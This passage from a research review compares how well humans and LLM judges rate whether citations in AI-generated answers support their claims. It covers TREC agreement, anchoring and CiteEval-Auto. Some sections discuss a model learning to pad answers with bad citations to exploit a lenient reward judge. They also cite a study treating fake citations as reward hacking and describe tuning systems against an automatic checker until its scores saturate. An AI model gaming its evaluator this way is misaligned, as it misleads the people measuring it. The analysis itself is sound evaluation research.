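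In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators labeled the same 49 claims and agreed on 87.8% of them. With so few claims, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 94%. The researchers considered the agreement high enough to have one person label each of the remaining claims.

### People and GPT-4o at TREC

In a much larger study, Thakur and colleagues compared trained human judges with GPT-4o. The judges rated answers from 45 submissions to the 2024 TREC track on 36 topics. They made 6,742 judgments from scratch on 22 topics, and 4,165 on the other 14 while seeing GPT-4o's labels.

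Human judges and GPT-4o chose the same one of three support levels 56% of the time when the judges worked from scratch and 72% of the time when they could see GPT-4o's label. Thakur and colleagues do not report kappa for these judgments, but their published totals imply values of about 0.33 and 0.57, respectively.

| GPT-4o's label compared with the human judge's | From scratch | GPT-4o's label visible |
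|---|---|---|
| Same | 56.0% | 72.1% |
| One level higher | 24.9% | 13.8% |
| Two levels higher | 5.9% | 6.3% |
| One level lower | 11.7% | 6.6% |
| Two levels lower | 1.5% | 1.2% |

GPT-4o was more lenient than the human judge. In the from-scratch condition, it gave a higher label 31% of the time and a lower one 13% of the time. The most common disagreement, at 15.1% of all judgments, was GPT-4o choosing "partial support" where the human judge chose "no support". With TREC's weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, the human labels averaged 0.53 and GPT-4o's averaged 0.64.

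People and GPT-4o agreed much more about which systems were best than about individual judgments, because individual differences partly cancel out over hundreds of judgments. Kendall's tau between their rankings of the 45 submissions was above 0.79 for both precision and recall in both conditions, which means they put roughly nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order. Upadhyay and colleagues found a similarly close match between rankings the following year, with a different model as the judge.

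Each figure compares one human label with one GPT-4o label, so it does not measure how well people agree with each other. A 56% match could result from inconsistent human labels, inconsistent GPT-4o labels or a scale that nobody can apply consistently.

### Did the visible labels influence the judges?

The increase from 56% to 72% may not be due entirely to the visible labels, because the two conditions also used different topics. GPT-4o chose "partial support", the label that people disputed most often, for 35.9% of the judgments in the first condition and 31.9% in the second. That difference explains very little of the increase. If human judges had accepted each label as often as they did when working from scratch, the new mix of labels would have raised the match only to about 57%. The second set of topics may have been easier in other ways, which the data can't rule out.

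Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a value one has just seen. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes the classic demonstration, in which people watched a wheel of fortune before estimating the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Their estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

When judges could see GPT-4o's labels, almost all of the extra agreement came from judgments that would have been one level apart. The share two levels apart was about 7.5% whether or not they saw the labels. Judges accepted 33% of GPT-4o's "partial support" labels when working from scratch and 59% when they could see the label. This is what one would expect if people deferred to the model on close calls and overruled it when they were sure, though the different topics prevent a firm conclusion. Some judges may instead have been correcting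 mistakes, since GPT-4o's label is more informative than a random label. For example, seeing "full support" might lead someone about to choose "no support" to look again and find a line they had missed. If that happened often, however, there should have been fewer large disagreements when the labels were visible.

A randomized experiment on another kind of labeling makes anchoring more plausible. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to mark themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, in excerpts from community discussions. Some participants saw a language model's suggestions, which strongly influenced their choices. The model scored significantly better when graded against these participants' labels than against labels from people who had worked unaided.

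The suggestions did not save time. In the main experiment, people with suggestions averaged between 66 and 91 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for people without them, although some of the extra time went on a question about whether the suggestions had helped. They also reported feeling more confident. Judging themes is more subjective than judging support, so suggestions may affect citation ratings less. But choosing between partial and no support is often subjective too, and that is where the TREC labels moved closest to GPT-4o's.

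A fair test would randomly split judges into two groups, give both groups the same citations, and show GPT-4o's labels to only one group. Until someone does this, the 56% match is better evidence of how well GPT-4o agrees with people. The 72% match mainly reflects how often people leave GPT-4o's labels unchanged, so anyone who uses labels made this way as gold labels for testing GPT-4o is likely to overrate it.

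### Who was right about the disputed citations?

Thakur and colleagues sampled 537 disagreements between GPT-4o and the original human judge, about 15 per topic, and had another person judge them from scratch. This independent judge agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original judge.

| Condition of the original judgment | Matched GPT-4o | Matched the original judge | Matched neither |
|---|---|---|---|
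| From scratch | 51%, kappa 0.29 | 31%, kappa −0.03 | 18% |
| GPT-4o's label visible | 52%, kappa 0.27 | 37%, kappa 0.07 | 11% |

The very low kappa of −0.03 between two people comes from a sample of only those citations on which the original judge and GPT-4o had disagreed, so it doesn't measure ordinary agreement. The sample leaves out the easy cases that everyone would have rated the same way. It also includes many of the original judge's worst mistakes, because a mistake usually produces a disagreement.

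No one collected the independent judge's ratings of the citations on which the original judge and GPT-4o agreed. If we guess that the independent judge would have accepted 90% of those shared labels, their overall agreement in the from-scratch condition would be about 64% with the original judge (0.56 × 0.90 + 0.44 × 0.31) and about 73% with GPT-4o. The gap of 9 percentage points does not depend on this guess, because when the original judge and GPT-4o gave the same label, the independent judge must agree with both or neither. GPT-4o therefore has a modest advantage in this condition and a smaller one, of about 4 points, in the other.

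Even this advantage rests on one person's judgment. The independent judge rated 50% of the disputed citations as full support, whereas the original judges had rated 47% of them as no support. A more lenient judge will tend to agree with a more lenient model. Thakur and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, rate the same citations. It agreed much more with GPT-4o (kappa 0.60 and 0.46) than with the original judges (−0.20 and −0.06). This is weak evidence that GPT-4o was right, because the two models may share rating tendencies. Both rated about half of the citations as "partial support".

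The study casts serious doubt on treating one person's rating as correct. It gives much less reason to replace people with GPT-4o, since the independent judge also rejected nearly half of the model's disputed labels.

### Why people make mistakes

Thakur and colleagues read some of the disputed citations and found that human judges often failed to notice supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. For example, a sentence in an AI answer said that Taylor Swift's romance with Joe Jonas was age-appropriate because both were 19. The passage gave both ages and called the romance "perfectly age-appropriate", but the human judge chose "no support".

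Prior knowledge of the topic may explain a mistake in the other direction. A judge rated as fully supported a sentence that said Swift started dating Harry Styles soon after breaking up with Conor Kennedy. The cited passage introduces a list of her relationships, and the part that Thakur and colleagues quote mentions Kennedy but not Styles. They considered GPT-4o's rating of "no support" correct.

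GPT-4o made different mistakes. It sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence and too readily rated the sentence as fully supported. It could also treat related terms, such as "police" and "security specialists", as synonyms, and it tended to rate passages as partial support when they shared only a theme with the sentence.

Raters also disagree because some are stricter than others, and more careful reading would not remove these differences. One of the three raters for *SimInter* marked only 24.8% of claims as fully supported, far fewer than the other two did. The experts who rejected the answer about John Mayer's charity work were similarly strict.

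### Remedies and their costs

Pilots help turn unstated assumptions into written rules. Rashkin and colleagues had raters explain every verdict in a pilot of 50 to 100 items for each type of text, and revised the instructions where the explanations revealed common errors. Raters later collected difficult cases for the researchers to decide, and the recurring ones were added to the guidelines. In the project lead's first audit of the summary task, 67% of the sampled judgments passed, though the sample was only about half a dozen. From the fourth audit on, all the sampled judgments passed.

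Another remedy is to make raters give evidence. Liu and colleagues asked them to copy the sentences that supported a statement whenever they chose full or partial support. This should catch raters who rely on memory, since they would have nothing to copy, but it can't catch those who choose "no support" because they missed the relevant line. CiteEval requires raters to edit the citations before rating them, so anyone who gives a low rating has to identify a specific problem, such as a missing source. But a rater who thinks the citations are perfect makes no edits and can give a 5 without any evidence.

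Combining several ratings reduces random errors. If each rater is right 85% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority of three is right 94% of the time and a majority of five 97%. These gains disappear if the raters all make the same mistake, such as accepting a vague summary that an expert would reject.

Discussion can resolve such cases, as it did for the two experts, but it hides how much the raters originally disagreed unless researchers save the first ratings. A confident rater can also talk another rater out of a correct rating.

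These remedies are expensive. Xu and colleagues paid $31.50 per answer for three passes, or $37,800 for 1,200 answers. The estimates below assume that a single pass cost a third of that, or $10.50 per answer, and that the other remedies would cost the same per pass.

| Remedy | Estimated cost at CiteEval's prices |
|---|---|
| Second and third passes | $21 per answer, or $25,200 for the benchmark |
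| One pilot round of 50 to 100 answers, with three passes each | $1,575 to $3,150 |
| Written explanations | $4 to $18 more per pass |
| Audit of 4% to 26% of the answers, with one pass each | about $500 to $3,300 |
| Third pass only where the first two disagree | $23.10 per answer if a fifth need it |

The estimate for written explanations comes from the raters in Hyderabad, who took 1.4 to 2.7 times as long per item in the pilots as at the start of the main work. It is probably too high, because the raters were also still learning the task during the pilots. The cost of CiteEval's edits can't be separated from the other costs, since every pass included them. The $37,800 covers only the main batch. It excludes the three pilot rounds and presumably the salaries of the staff who audited the results.

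Ratings can be much cheaper. Liu and colleagues paid $1.00 for each answer with citations, which took about four minutes to rate, but they usually had only one rating per answer, and their raters didn't have to consider sources the system had not cited. The compromise in the last row of the table would save about a quarter of CiteEval's cost, but raters would need a third opinion more often on long answers, which contain more statements to disagree about.

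Even the cheaper methods become impractical for comparing many systems. Xu and colleagues scored 36,000 answers automatically. Having people rate those answers at $31.50 each would have cost more than $1.1 million.

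## How well do automatic raters match human ratings?

Automatic ratings are affordable, but they are useful only if they resemble the ratings that people would have given.

### Entailment models

AutoAIS, the automatic version of AIS, joins the text of all the sources cited for a statement. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters takes this text as the premise and the statement as the hypothesis, and outputs 1 if the statement follows from the sources and 0 if it doesn't. The answer's citation recall is the average of these scores over all its statements.

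ALCE uses the same procedure for recall and adds more checks for precision. If an answer cites P1, P2 and P4 for the Eiffel Tower statement, the model makes seven checks: the three sources together, each source alone, and each pair left when one source is removed. If every check is correct, recall is 1 and precision is 2/3. But if the model wrongly finds that the three sources together don't support the statement, for example because it fails to combine the date from P1 with the height from P2, both scores fall to 0.

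Gao and colleagues' comparison with human ratings can't isolate the model's mistakes on precision, because their raters followed a more lenient rule.

Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024) tested partial support directly in *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation*. They used seven programs to score 12,681 pairs of statements and citations that Liu and colleagues' raters had labeled as full, partial or no support. For AutoAIS, the score was the probability that the model assigned to the output 1.

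The table gives the ROC-AUC for two of the programs. This is the chance that a program scores a randomly chosen pair from the better-supported group higher than one from the other group. Guessing would give 50% and perfect separation 100%.

| Groups compared | AutoAIS | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Full and no support | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| Full and partial support | 82.3% | 75.9% |
| Partial and no support | 74.2% | 79.9% |

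AutoAIS was good at separating full support from no support but much worse when one of the groups was partial support. BERTScore measures how similar the words of two texts are in meaning rather than testing entailment, which may be why it was better at separating partial support from no support and worse at detecting a missing detail. In one of the paper's examples, the source confirms that Macquarie Island is the most humid place in Australia but not that it lies off the coast of Tasmania. Three programs gave this claim and source clearly inconsistent scores.

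Some of the programs' apparent errors may come from how the test was built. Most of the programs could read only 512 words at a time, so the researchers cut the cited web pages into pieces of up to 150 words. They labeled a piece as full or partial support if it contained the evidence that human raters had copied out. If the evidence for a fully supported statement was split between two pieces, a program could be marked wrong for correctly judging that one piece was not enough. The human labels were also imperfect, since pairs of Liu and colleagues' raters had agreed only 82% of the time.

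*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites AttributionBench, a 2024 benchmark, as evidence that judging whether a citation supports a claim is hard even for strong language models.

### CiteEval-Auto

CiteEval's human raters considered more than support, and Xu and colleagues designed CiteEval-Auto to have GPT-4o follow the same steps.

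The first step, called context attribution, is to decide where each statement's content came from. GPT-4o receives the question, the retrieved passages and the whole answer with its citations removed, so that they can't influence the decision. The score excludes statements that did not come from the retrieved passages. In a test on 200 answers, GPT-4o excluded 94% of the statements that people had excluded, and 91% of its exclusions were correct. One of its main difficulties was distinguishing the answering model's own knowledge from the content of the passages. Such an error can be serious because it can remove an unsupported statement from the score.

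GPT-4o then proposes deleting or adding citations for the remaining statements, choosing from the same six reasons the human raters had. After listing these edits, it rates the original citations from 1 to 5 under the same guidelines.

CiteEval-Auto also calculates a second rating from the edits alone. Xu and colleagues used linear regression on the human ratings of those 200 answers to estimate how much each type of edit should change a rating:

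r = b + Σ dₖ × (nₖ / n)

Here b is a constant, n is the number of edit decisions for the statement, nₖ is the number of decisions of type k, and dₖ is the estimated penalty for that type. Suppose that b is 5 and, using invented penalties, that keeping a citation has a penalty of 0, deleting an irrelevant one 3, and adding missing evidence 4. If an answer cites P1, P2 and P4, the decisions are to keep P1, keep P2 and delete P4, so the rating is 5 − 3 × 1/3 = 4. If it cites only P1, the decisions are to keep P1 and add P2, so the rating is 5 − 4 × 1/2 = 3.

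If kept citations count as decisions, as they do in the published edit statistics, dividing by n means that an irrelevant citation lowers the rating less when there are more good citations alongside it. With nine good citations and one irrelevant one, the rating would be 4.7.

The final score is a weighted average of the two ratings. Its Pearson correlation with human ratings of single statements is 0.731, only slightly higher than the correlations for each rating alone (0.710 and 0.711). Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship.

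The table compares CiteEval-Auto with three earlier metrics on another 1,000 answers, in the Full scenario and in the Cited scenario, which leaves out uncited statements.

| Metric | Full, Pearson | Cited, Pearson | Cited, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteEval-Auto | 0.731 | 0.469 | 0.441 |
| LongCite's recall | 0.607 | 0.329 | 0.275 |
| AttrScore, strict version with GPT-4-turbo | 0.459 | 0.459 | 0.281 |
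| AutoAIS recall | 0.409 | 0.227 | 0.136 |

CiteEval-Auto matches human ratings much better than the other automatic raters in the Full scenario. In the Cited scenario, its lead over AttrScore is close to zero on Pearson correlation but still large on Spearman's rank correlation.

The comparison with AttrScore is hard to interpret because its published figures are identical to three decimal places in the two scenarios, while every other metric's figures change. This may be because AttrScore, which rates one citation at a time, was scored only on statements with citations in both scenarios. If so, the near tie in the Cited scenario is the fairer comparison.

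The large drop from Full to Cited for the other metrics suggests that much of their agreement with people comes from detecting missing citations. This is the easy part of the task, because human raters give a 1 to an uncited statement that needs a source, and a program can give it a low score without reading anything. Among statements that do have citations, CiteEval-Auto has a correlation of 0.469 with human ratings, so it accounts for only about 22% of their variation. The correlation may be low partly because people gave 62% of all rated statements a 5, and correlations tend to be lower when most ratings are the same.

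CiteEval-Auto has an advantage over the other metrics because it follows the annotators' own rubric and its penalties are derived from their ratings, whereas the others were built to measure support. A program that measured support perfectly would still disagree with these annotators about redundant citations and the unsigned blog P3. The results therefore show that CiteEval-Auto is better at predicting CiteEval ratings, but not that it is a better judge of support.

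A comparison within CiteEval-Auto avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate citations under the same guidelines without proposing edits, and its ratings matched human ratings much less closely than when it proposed edits. Having to name a specific fault apparently helps the model, and it may help human raters too.

The prompt's only worked example is stricter than the guidelines, so a model that imitates it would be too. In the example, one cited passage fully supports a sentence about time dilation, another is irrelevant, and a third passage could be added for credibility. These citations are rated 2, "poor", but the guidelines reserve that rating for more serious faults, so a 3 or 4 would fit better.

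### Eight judges and one adversarial report

Onweller and colleagues used an LLM to judge, yes or no, whether each cited page is relevant and whether it supports the facts. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as the judge.

They started with a long report covering 25 topics, from calculus to Antarctic penguins, and deliberately damaged about 60% of its cited claims. Their 19 methods included changing a date, reversing cause and effect, exaggerating a number, and linking to a real page on the wrong subject. One altered claim said that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms. The cited textbook page is relevant because it is about Taylor series, but it does not support the claim, since it defines them as infinite sums.

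The report contained 624 pairs of claims and citations, which required 1,248 decisions from each judge. To produce the gold labels, a panel of six language models first judged the pairs, then a person reviewed every decision and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed. Under the gold labels, 79.3% of the citations were relevant but only 18.4% supported their claims. Since about 40% of the claims had been left undamaged, many of those must also have lacked support.

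F1 here measures how well a judge rates citations, rather than how well an answer cites its sources. Precision is the share of the citations the judge accepted that it should have accepted, and recall is the share of the citations it should have accepted that it did accept.

| Judge | Relevance: F1 | Relevance: kappa | Support: F1 | Support: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
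| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.580 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 | 0.551 | 0.750 | 0.701 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.851 | 0.523 | 0.649 | 0.590 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.823 | 0.461 | 0.724 | 0.653 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.819 | 0.463 | 0.670 | 0.615 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.746 | 0.343 | 0.708 | 0.632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.726 | 0.675 |

Seven of the eight judges had a higher F1 for relevance than for support, but all eight had a higher kappa for support. A judge that accepted every citation as relevant would have a relevance F1 of 0.88, higher than six of the eight, and a kappa of 0. The confidence intervals for F1 on support all overlapped, so the test does not establish which judge is best at rating support. Price did not predict performance. Claude Opus 4.6 cost 49 times as much per decision as GPT-OSS-120B, while GPT-5-mini, the third-cheapest, had the highest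 F1 for relevance.

The wording of the relevance question in the prompt caused some of the disagreement. The question covered both whether the page was on the same topic and whether it provided "supporting information for the claims". Judges often disagreed about pages that met only the first condition, such as the one about Taylor series. All eight judges marked fewer pages as relevant than were marked relevant in the gold labels.

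The two models with the highest F1, GPT-5-mini for relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 for support, were both on the panel that produced the first labels. This probably helped them, because whenever the panel was unanimous and the reviewer confirmed its decision, the gold label matched the label from both models. Leung and colleagues reply that the 378 disputed decisions, which a person settled, allow an independent comparison. On those decisions, GPT-5-mini still had the highest F1 for relevance, at 0.832, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 0.672 for support, behind GPT-5.4-mini at 0.780.

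### Equal F1, different errors

F1 does not show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. A judge's false acceptance rate is the share of bad citations it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of good citations it rejects. Directional bias is a tendency toward one kind of error.

GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B have almost the same F1 for support, but their false rejection rates are 18.3% and 47.0%, respectively. The other numbers below are calculated from those rates, the F1 scores and the share of good citations, and they reproduce the published kappas.

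| Support decisions | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Good citations accepted | 94 | 61 |
| Good citations rejected | 21 | 54 |
| Bad citations accepted | 71 | 12 |
| Bad citations rejected | 438 | 497 |
| False acceptance rate | 14% | 2% |

The difference matters when the judge's verdicts are used as a reward in reinforcement learning, as they are for DR Tulu. If a model gets 1 point for each citation the judge accepts and 0 for each one it rejects, a bad citation earns an average of 0.14 points with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge and 0.02 with GPT-OSS-120B. Training with GPT-5.4-mini would therefore give the model a larger reward for padding its answers with bad citations.

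Now suppose the model also loses a point for each rejected citation. A good citation then scores an average of 0.63 points with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge and 0.06 with GPT-OSS-120B. Under the stricter judge, the model gains almost nothing by making a well-supported claim, so it may learn to make fewer claims or to hedge them.

These averages may understate the risk from a lenient judge, because its errors aren't random. If it regularly accepts one type of bad citation, such as a page that confirms everything in a claim except a name, a model in training can learn to produce that type. Leung and colleagues did not train a model with any of these judges, so this effect is a prediction.

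They conclude that the judges' main error in rating support is rejecting good citations, because the judges caught between 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of alteration. That is true of GPT-OSS-120B, but GPT-5.4-mini accepted more than three times as many bad citations as it rejected good ones, partly because the report contained so many bad citations.

The near tie in F1 also depends on that unusual mix. If both judges kept the same error rates on a set where 80% of the citations were good, GPT-5.4-mini's F1 would rise to 0.88 and GPT-OSS-120B's only to 0.69. GPT-5.4-mini would rate 68% of the citations as good, and GPT-OSS-120B would rate 43% as good. The real gap could be smaller, because ordinary citations are probably easier to judge than ones altered to deceive. Still, a ranking of judges from an adversarial test may not hold for everyday answers.

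### How strict should a judge be?

Differences in strictness between LLM judges can change a study's main result. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* used three LLM judges to check 11,943 claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro had made with citations to YouTube videos. The judges read each video's transcript, title, description and upload date. Depending on the topic, Gemini 3 Flash rated 3.8% to 6.0% of the claims unsupported, Grok 4.1 Fast 3.7% to 6.5%, and GPT-5.2 12.2% to 18.7%.

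Most of the gap comes from claims rejected as overstated, meaning that they exaggerated what the video said. The judges had to give a reason for each rejection, and GPT-5.2 gave this one for 60% to 66% of the claims it rejected, compared with 6% to 18% for the other two judges. On general-knowledge questions, if we ignore every rejection for overstatement, GPT-5.2's rejection rate falls from 18.7% to about 7.4%, compared with 5.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 5.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The three judges mostly disagreed about how much exaggeration to tolerate, and human raters disagree about this too.

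The researchers compared the judges with two people, who rated separate samples of about 100 claims.

| Agreement with | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 90.2% | 82.4% | 80.4% |
| Second annotator | 95.0% | 94.1% | 90.1% |

GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, which the researchers attribute to its stricter treatment of overstatement. Grok 4.1 Fast more often made the opposite error, accepting 14 claims that this annotator rejected.

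These samples provide little evidence about which judge's overall rate is right. Each contained equal numbers of claims that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted and rejected, although it had rejected only about one claim in twenty overall. The gap between the judges' overall rates, 4% and 19%, comes from claims that GPT-5.2 rejected and Gemini 3 Flash accepted. Each sample probably included only a handful of these among its 50 or so accepted claims.

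Gemini 3 Flash's perfect record with the second annotator is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the sample was small. It caught all 46 claims that this annotator considered unsupported, so the roughly 50 sampled claims it accepted were all supported by the annotator's judgment. Up to about 6% of all the claims it accepted could still be unsupported, which would be enough to double its unsupported rate.

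Goo and colleagues found a similar spread in text. Five automatic raters judged the same answers to scientific questions, and their estimates of the share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%. The raters mostly agreed on which citations were good but not on which were bad. Among the three that gave continuous scores, agreement on bad citations was 0.27 to 0.30. If two raters each flagged 100 citations, a value of 0.28 would mean they shared only 28.

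Goo and colleagues also tested the five raters on 208 claims and passages from SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human labels.

| Rater | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore, 3-billion-parameter model | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's citation checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa, an entailment model | 25% | 97% |

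AttrScore and DeBERTa seem to rate claims very differently mainly because they use different cut-offs for what counts as supported. When Goo and colleagues set those cut-offs aside and compared how well the raters' scores separated supported from unsupported claims, the ROC-AUC was 88% for AttrScore, 90% for DeBERTa and 87% for GPT-4o. A developer who finds a rater too strict may therefore only need to change its cut-off.

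Correcting a published rate is harder, because error rates change from one set of citations to another. DeBERTa rated 75% of the supported claims in SciFact as unsupported. At that error rate on the AI systems' answers, it would have rated at least 75% of their citations as unsupported, but none of the five raters rated more than about 18% that way.

Goo and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold from human labels. A developer collects citations that people have marked as unsupported, has the automatic rater score them, and puts the scores in order from lowest to highest. To catch at least a share 1 − α of bad citations, the threshold is the score at position

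k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where n is the number of labeled bad citations and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 of them and a target of 90%, k is 90, so the rater flags every citation that scores no higher than the 90th. The probability that it catches a new bad citation is then at least 90%, however poor the rater is.

With a poor rater, the method keeps its safety guarantee by flagging many good citations too, which means extra checking. The guarantee holds only if the new bad citations resemble the labeled ones. If they are subtler, the rater will miss more of them, and the developer will need to collect new labels.

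### High agreement on easy tests

High agreement with human labels is weaker evidence of a rater's accuracy when nearly all the citations are good. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses an LLM judge to decide whether cited works exist, which is a simpler question than whether they support a claim. The judge matched hand-checked labels on 48 of 50 citations (96%), meeting the study's 90% requirement. But 44 of the 50 citations were real, so a program that always answered "real" would have scored 88%.

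On a harder check, the judge was 72% accurate, compared with 55% for always answering "real", and it found 78% of the 73 fabricated citations. This accuracy is lower than on the easier check, but it is much better evidence that the judge works. However, one person supplied all the human labels.

Agreement also depends on how finely a judge has to classify a citation. *GANDR* (2026) presents a legal question-answering system with a model that checks its citations. Two people with legal training labeled a sample of claims. For finding claims that needed attention, the checker had a precision of 0.802 and a recall of 0.875. When it chose among four labels (supported, partially supported, unsupported or miscited), it matched the human label only 45.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.275. The least reliable label was "miscited", which was right for 15 of the 35 claims that received it.

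Such a checker is useful for flagging doubtful claims for a lawyer, who will read the source anyway, but would be much less useful for counting how often a system miscites the law. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) also concludes that checking whether a legal authority supports a claim remains difficult even once the authority has been identified.

Li and colleagues report much higher agreement for their judge of Chinese legal citations than *GANDR* does for its judge. Its kappa with a legal expert was 0.82 for labels and 0.87 for the scores calculated from them. The second figure is higher because some labels share a score. For example, a report that describes a law with a "minor omission" gets the same score as one that is fully consistent with it. Their judge also had to decide whether a cited law or case exists, which is usually more clear-cut than how far it supports a claim, so the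 difference from *GANDR* doesn't show that one judge is better.

### Ranking systems and judging citations

Many evaluations are meant only to identify the best system. Thakur and colleagues found that in the 2024 TREC track, GPT-4o ranked systems much as people did, even though it matched their labels on only 56% of citations. The following year, the organizers used 17 questions to compare human assessors with GPT-OSS 120B, one of the judges that Leung and colleagues tested.

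Upadhyay and colleagues describe the match between GPT-OSS 120B's ranking of the runs and the assessors' ranking as strong. The published weighted recall scores of the 55 runs that both rated give a Kendall's tau of about 0.84, which means that roughly 92% of the pairs of runs are in the same order in both rankings.

The scores themselves were much further apart. GPT-OSS 120B gave every run a higher score than the assessors did, by amounts that varied a lot between runs. Average weighted recall was about 0.42 with the assessors' ratings and about 0.55 with the model's.

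| Run | Assessors' score and rank | GPT-OSS 120B's score and rank |
|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.844, 1st | 0.952, 1st |
| lg_nt_q4d12l3_c | 0.484, 17th | 0.793, 6th |
| rag25_qwen3_20_ag | 0.458, 22nd | 0.508, 35th |
| hltcoe-gpt5.searcher | 0.412, 28th | 0.680, 16th |
| uema2lab_rag_fewdoc | 0.107, 50th | 0.285, 49th |

Upadhyay and colleagues do not report how often the labels on single citations matched, but the minimum disagreement can be worked out from the averages. A sentence's score rises by 1 when its label changes from no support to full support, and by 0.5 when it changes by one level. For GPT-OSS 120B's average to be 0.13 higher than the assessors', their labels must have differed on at least one sentence in eight, or one in four if most labels differed by a single level, as they did in 2024. Any sentences that GPT-OSS 120B rated lower than the assessors did would add to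 the disagreement.

GPT-OSS 120B was too lenient in the TREC test, but it was one of the strictest judges of support in Leung and colleagues' test. The two tests used different prompts, grades and kinds of citations, and the TREC assessors may have been stricter than the people and models that produced Leung and colleagues' labels. A model's tendency to be too lenient or too strict apparently isn't fixed, so a developer has to measure it again for each new task.

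The high tau is also partly due to the wide range of systems. The assessors' scores ran from 0.03 to 0.84, and almost any sensible judge would rank a run near the top of that range above one near the bottom. Among the 25 runs that scored between 0.34 and 0.49, GPT-OSS 120B reversed the assessors' order for about 24% of the pairs, which gives a tau of only about 0.52. A developer comparing two versions of the same system is usually comparing scores that are close together like these.

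An automatic judge that ranks systems reliably can stop doing so once developers design systems around it. For *Insider Knowledge* (2026), researchers entered systems in several 2025 TREC tracks and removed citations that failed an automatic check similar to the one used for scoring. In RAGTIME, a track that scores citations automatically, this raised support from 0.83 to 0.99. The variants of their system all scored between 0.97 and 0.99, so the judge's scores no longer distinguished them.

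In the RAG track, where people rated the citations, the researchers' methods had weighted precision between 0.59 and 0.80. The two tracks set different tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But the human ratings showed large differences between methods, while the automatic scores were too close to the maximum to show much difference. The researchers describe the filtering as circular and treat the result as a successful attack on the automatic judge.

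## How often do relevant citations fail to support their sentences?

Early AI search products often cited pages that did not support the sentences citing them. Liu and colleagues asked four of these products 1,450 questions in February and March 2023. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of statements, and 74.5% of citations met the study's precision rule.

| Product | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
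|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat often gave no citations, which lowered the average recall. The other three products averaged 65%. Recall also varied by question type, averaging 63.4% for questions with a short factual answer but 44.3% for essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam, which a single web page rarely answers.

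Products with more precise citations tended to seem less useful, with a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains this. For example, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. Its sources supported what it copied, but none of it answered the question. The correlation comes from only four products with similar usefulness scores, so it is weak evidence about individual answers. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* also found a link between copying and support. Gemini 2.5 Pro's claims about videos were more likely to be unsupported when they used different vocabulary from the videos.

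The 2023 audit can't show how often relevant citations fail to support their sentences, because its "no support" label covers both pages on the wrong subject and pages on the right subject that lack the claim.

### Relevance and support in 14 models

Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PwC rated relevance and support separately in May 2026. They gave 130 questions from two existing benchmarks to 14 models, all available by early 2026. The models ran as research agents, which search the web repeatedly before writing a long report. The team checked whether each link worked and used an LLM to judge whether the cited page was on the sentence's topic and whether it supported the sentence's facts.

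| Model | Link works | Same topic | Facts supported | Relevant citations without support (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% | 35% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% | 41% |
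| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% | 41% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 55% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% | 43% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% | 64% |

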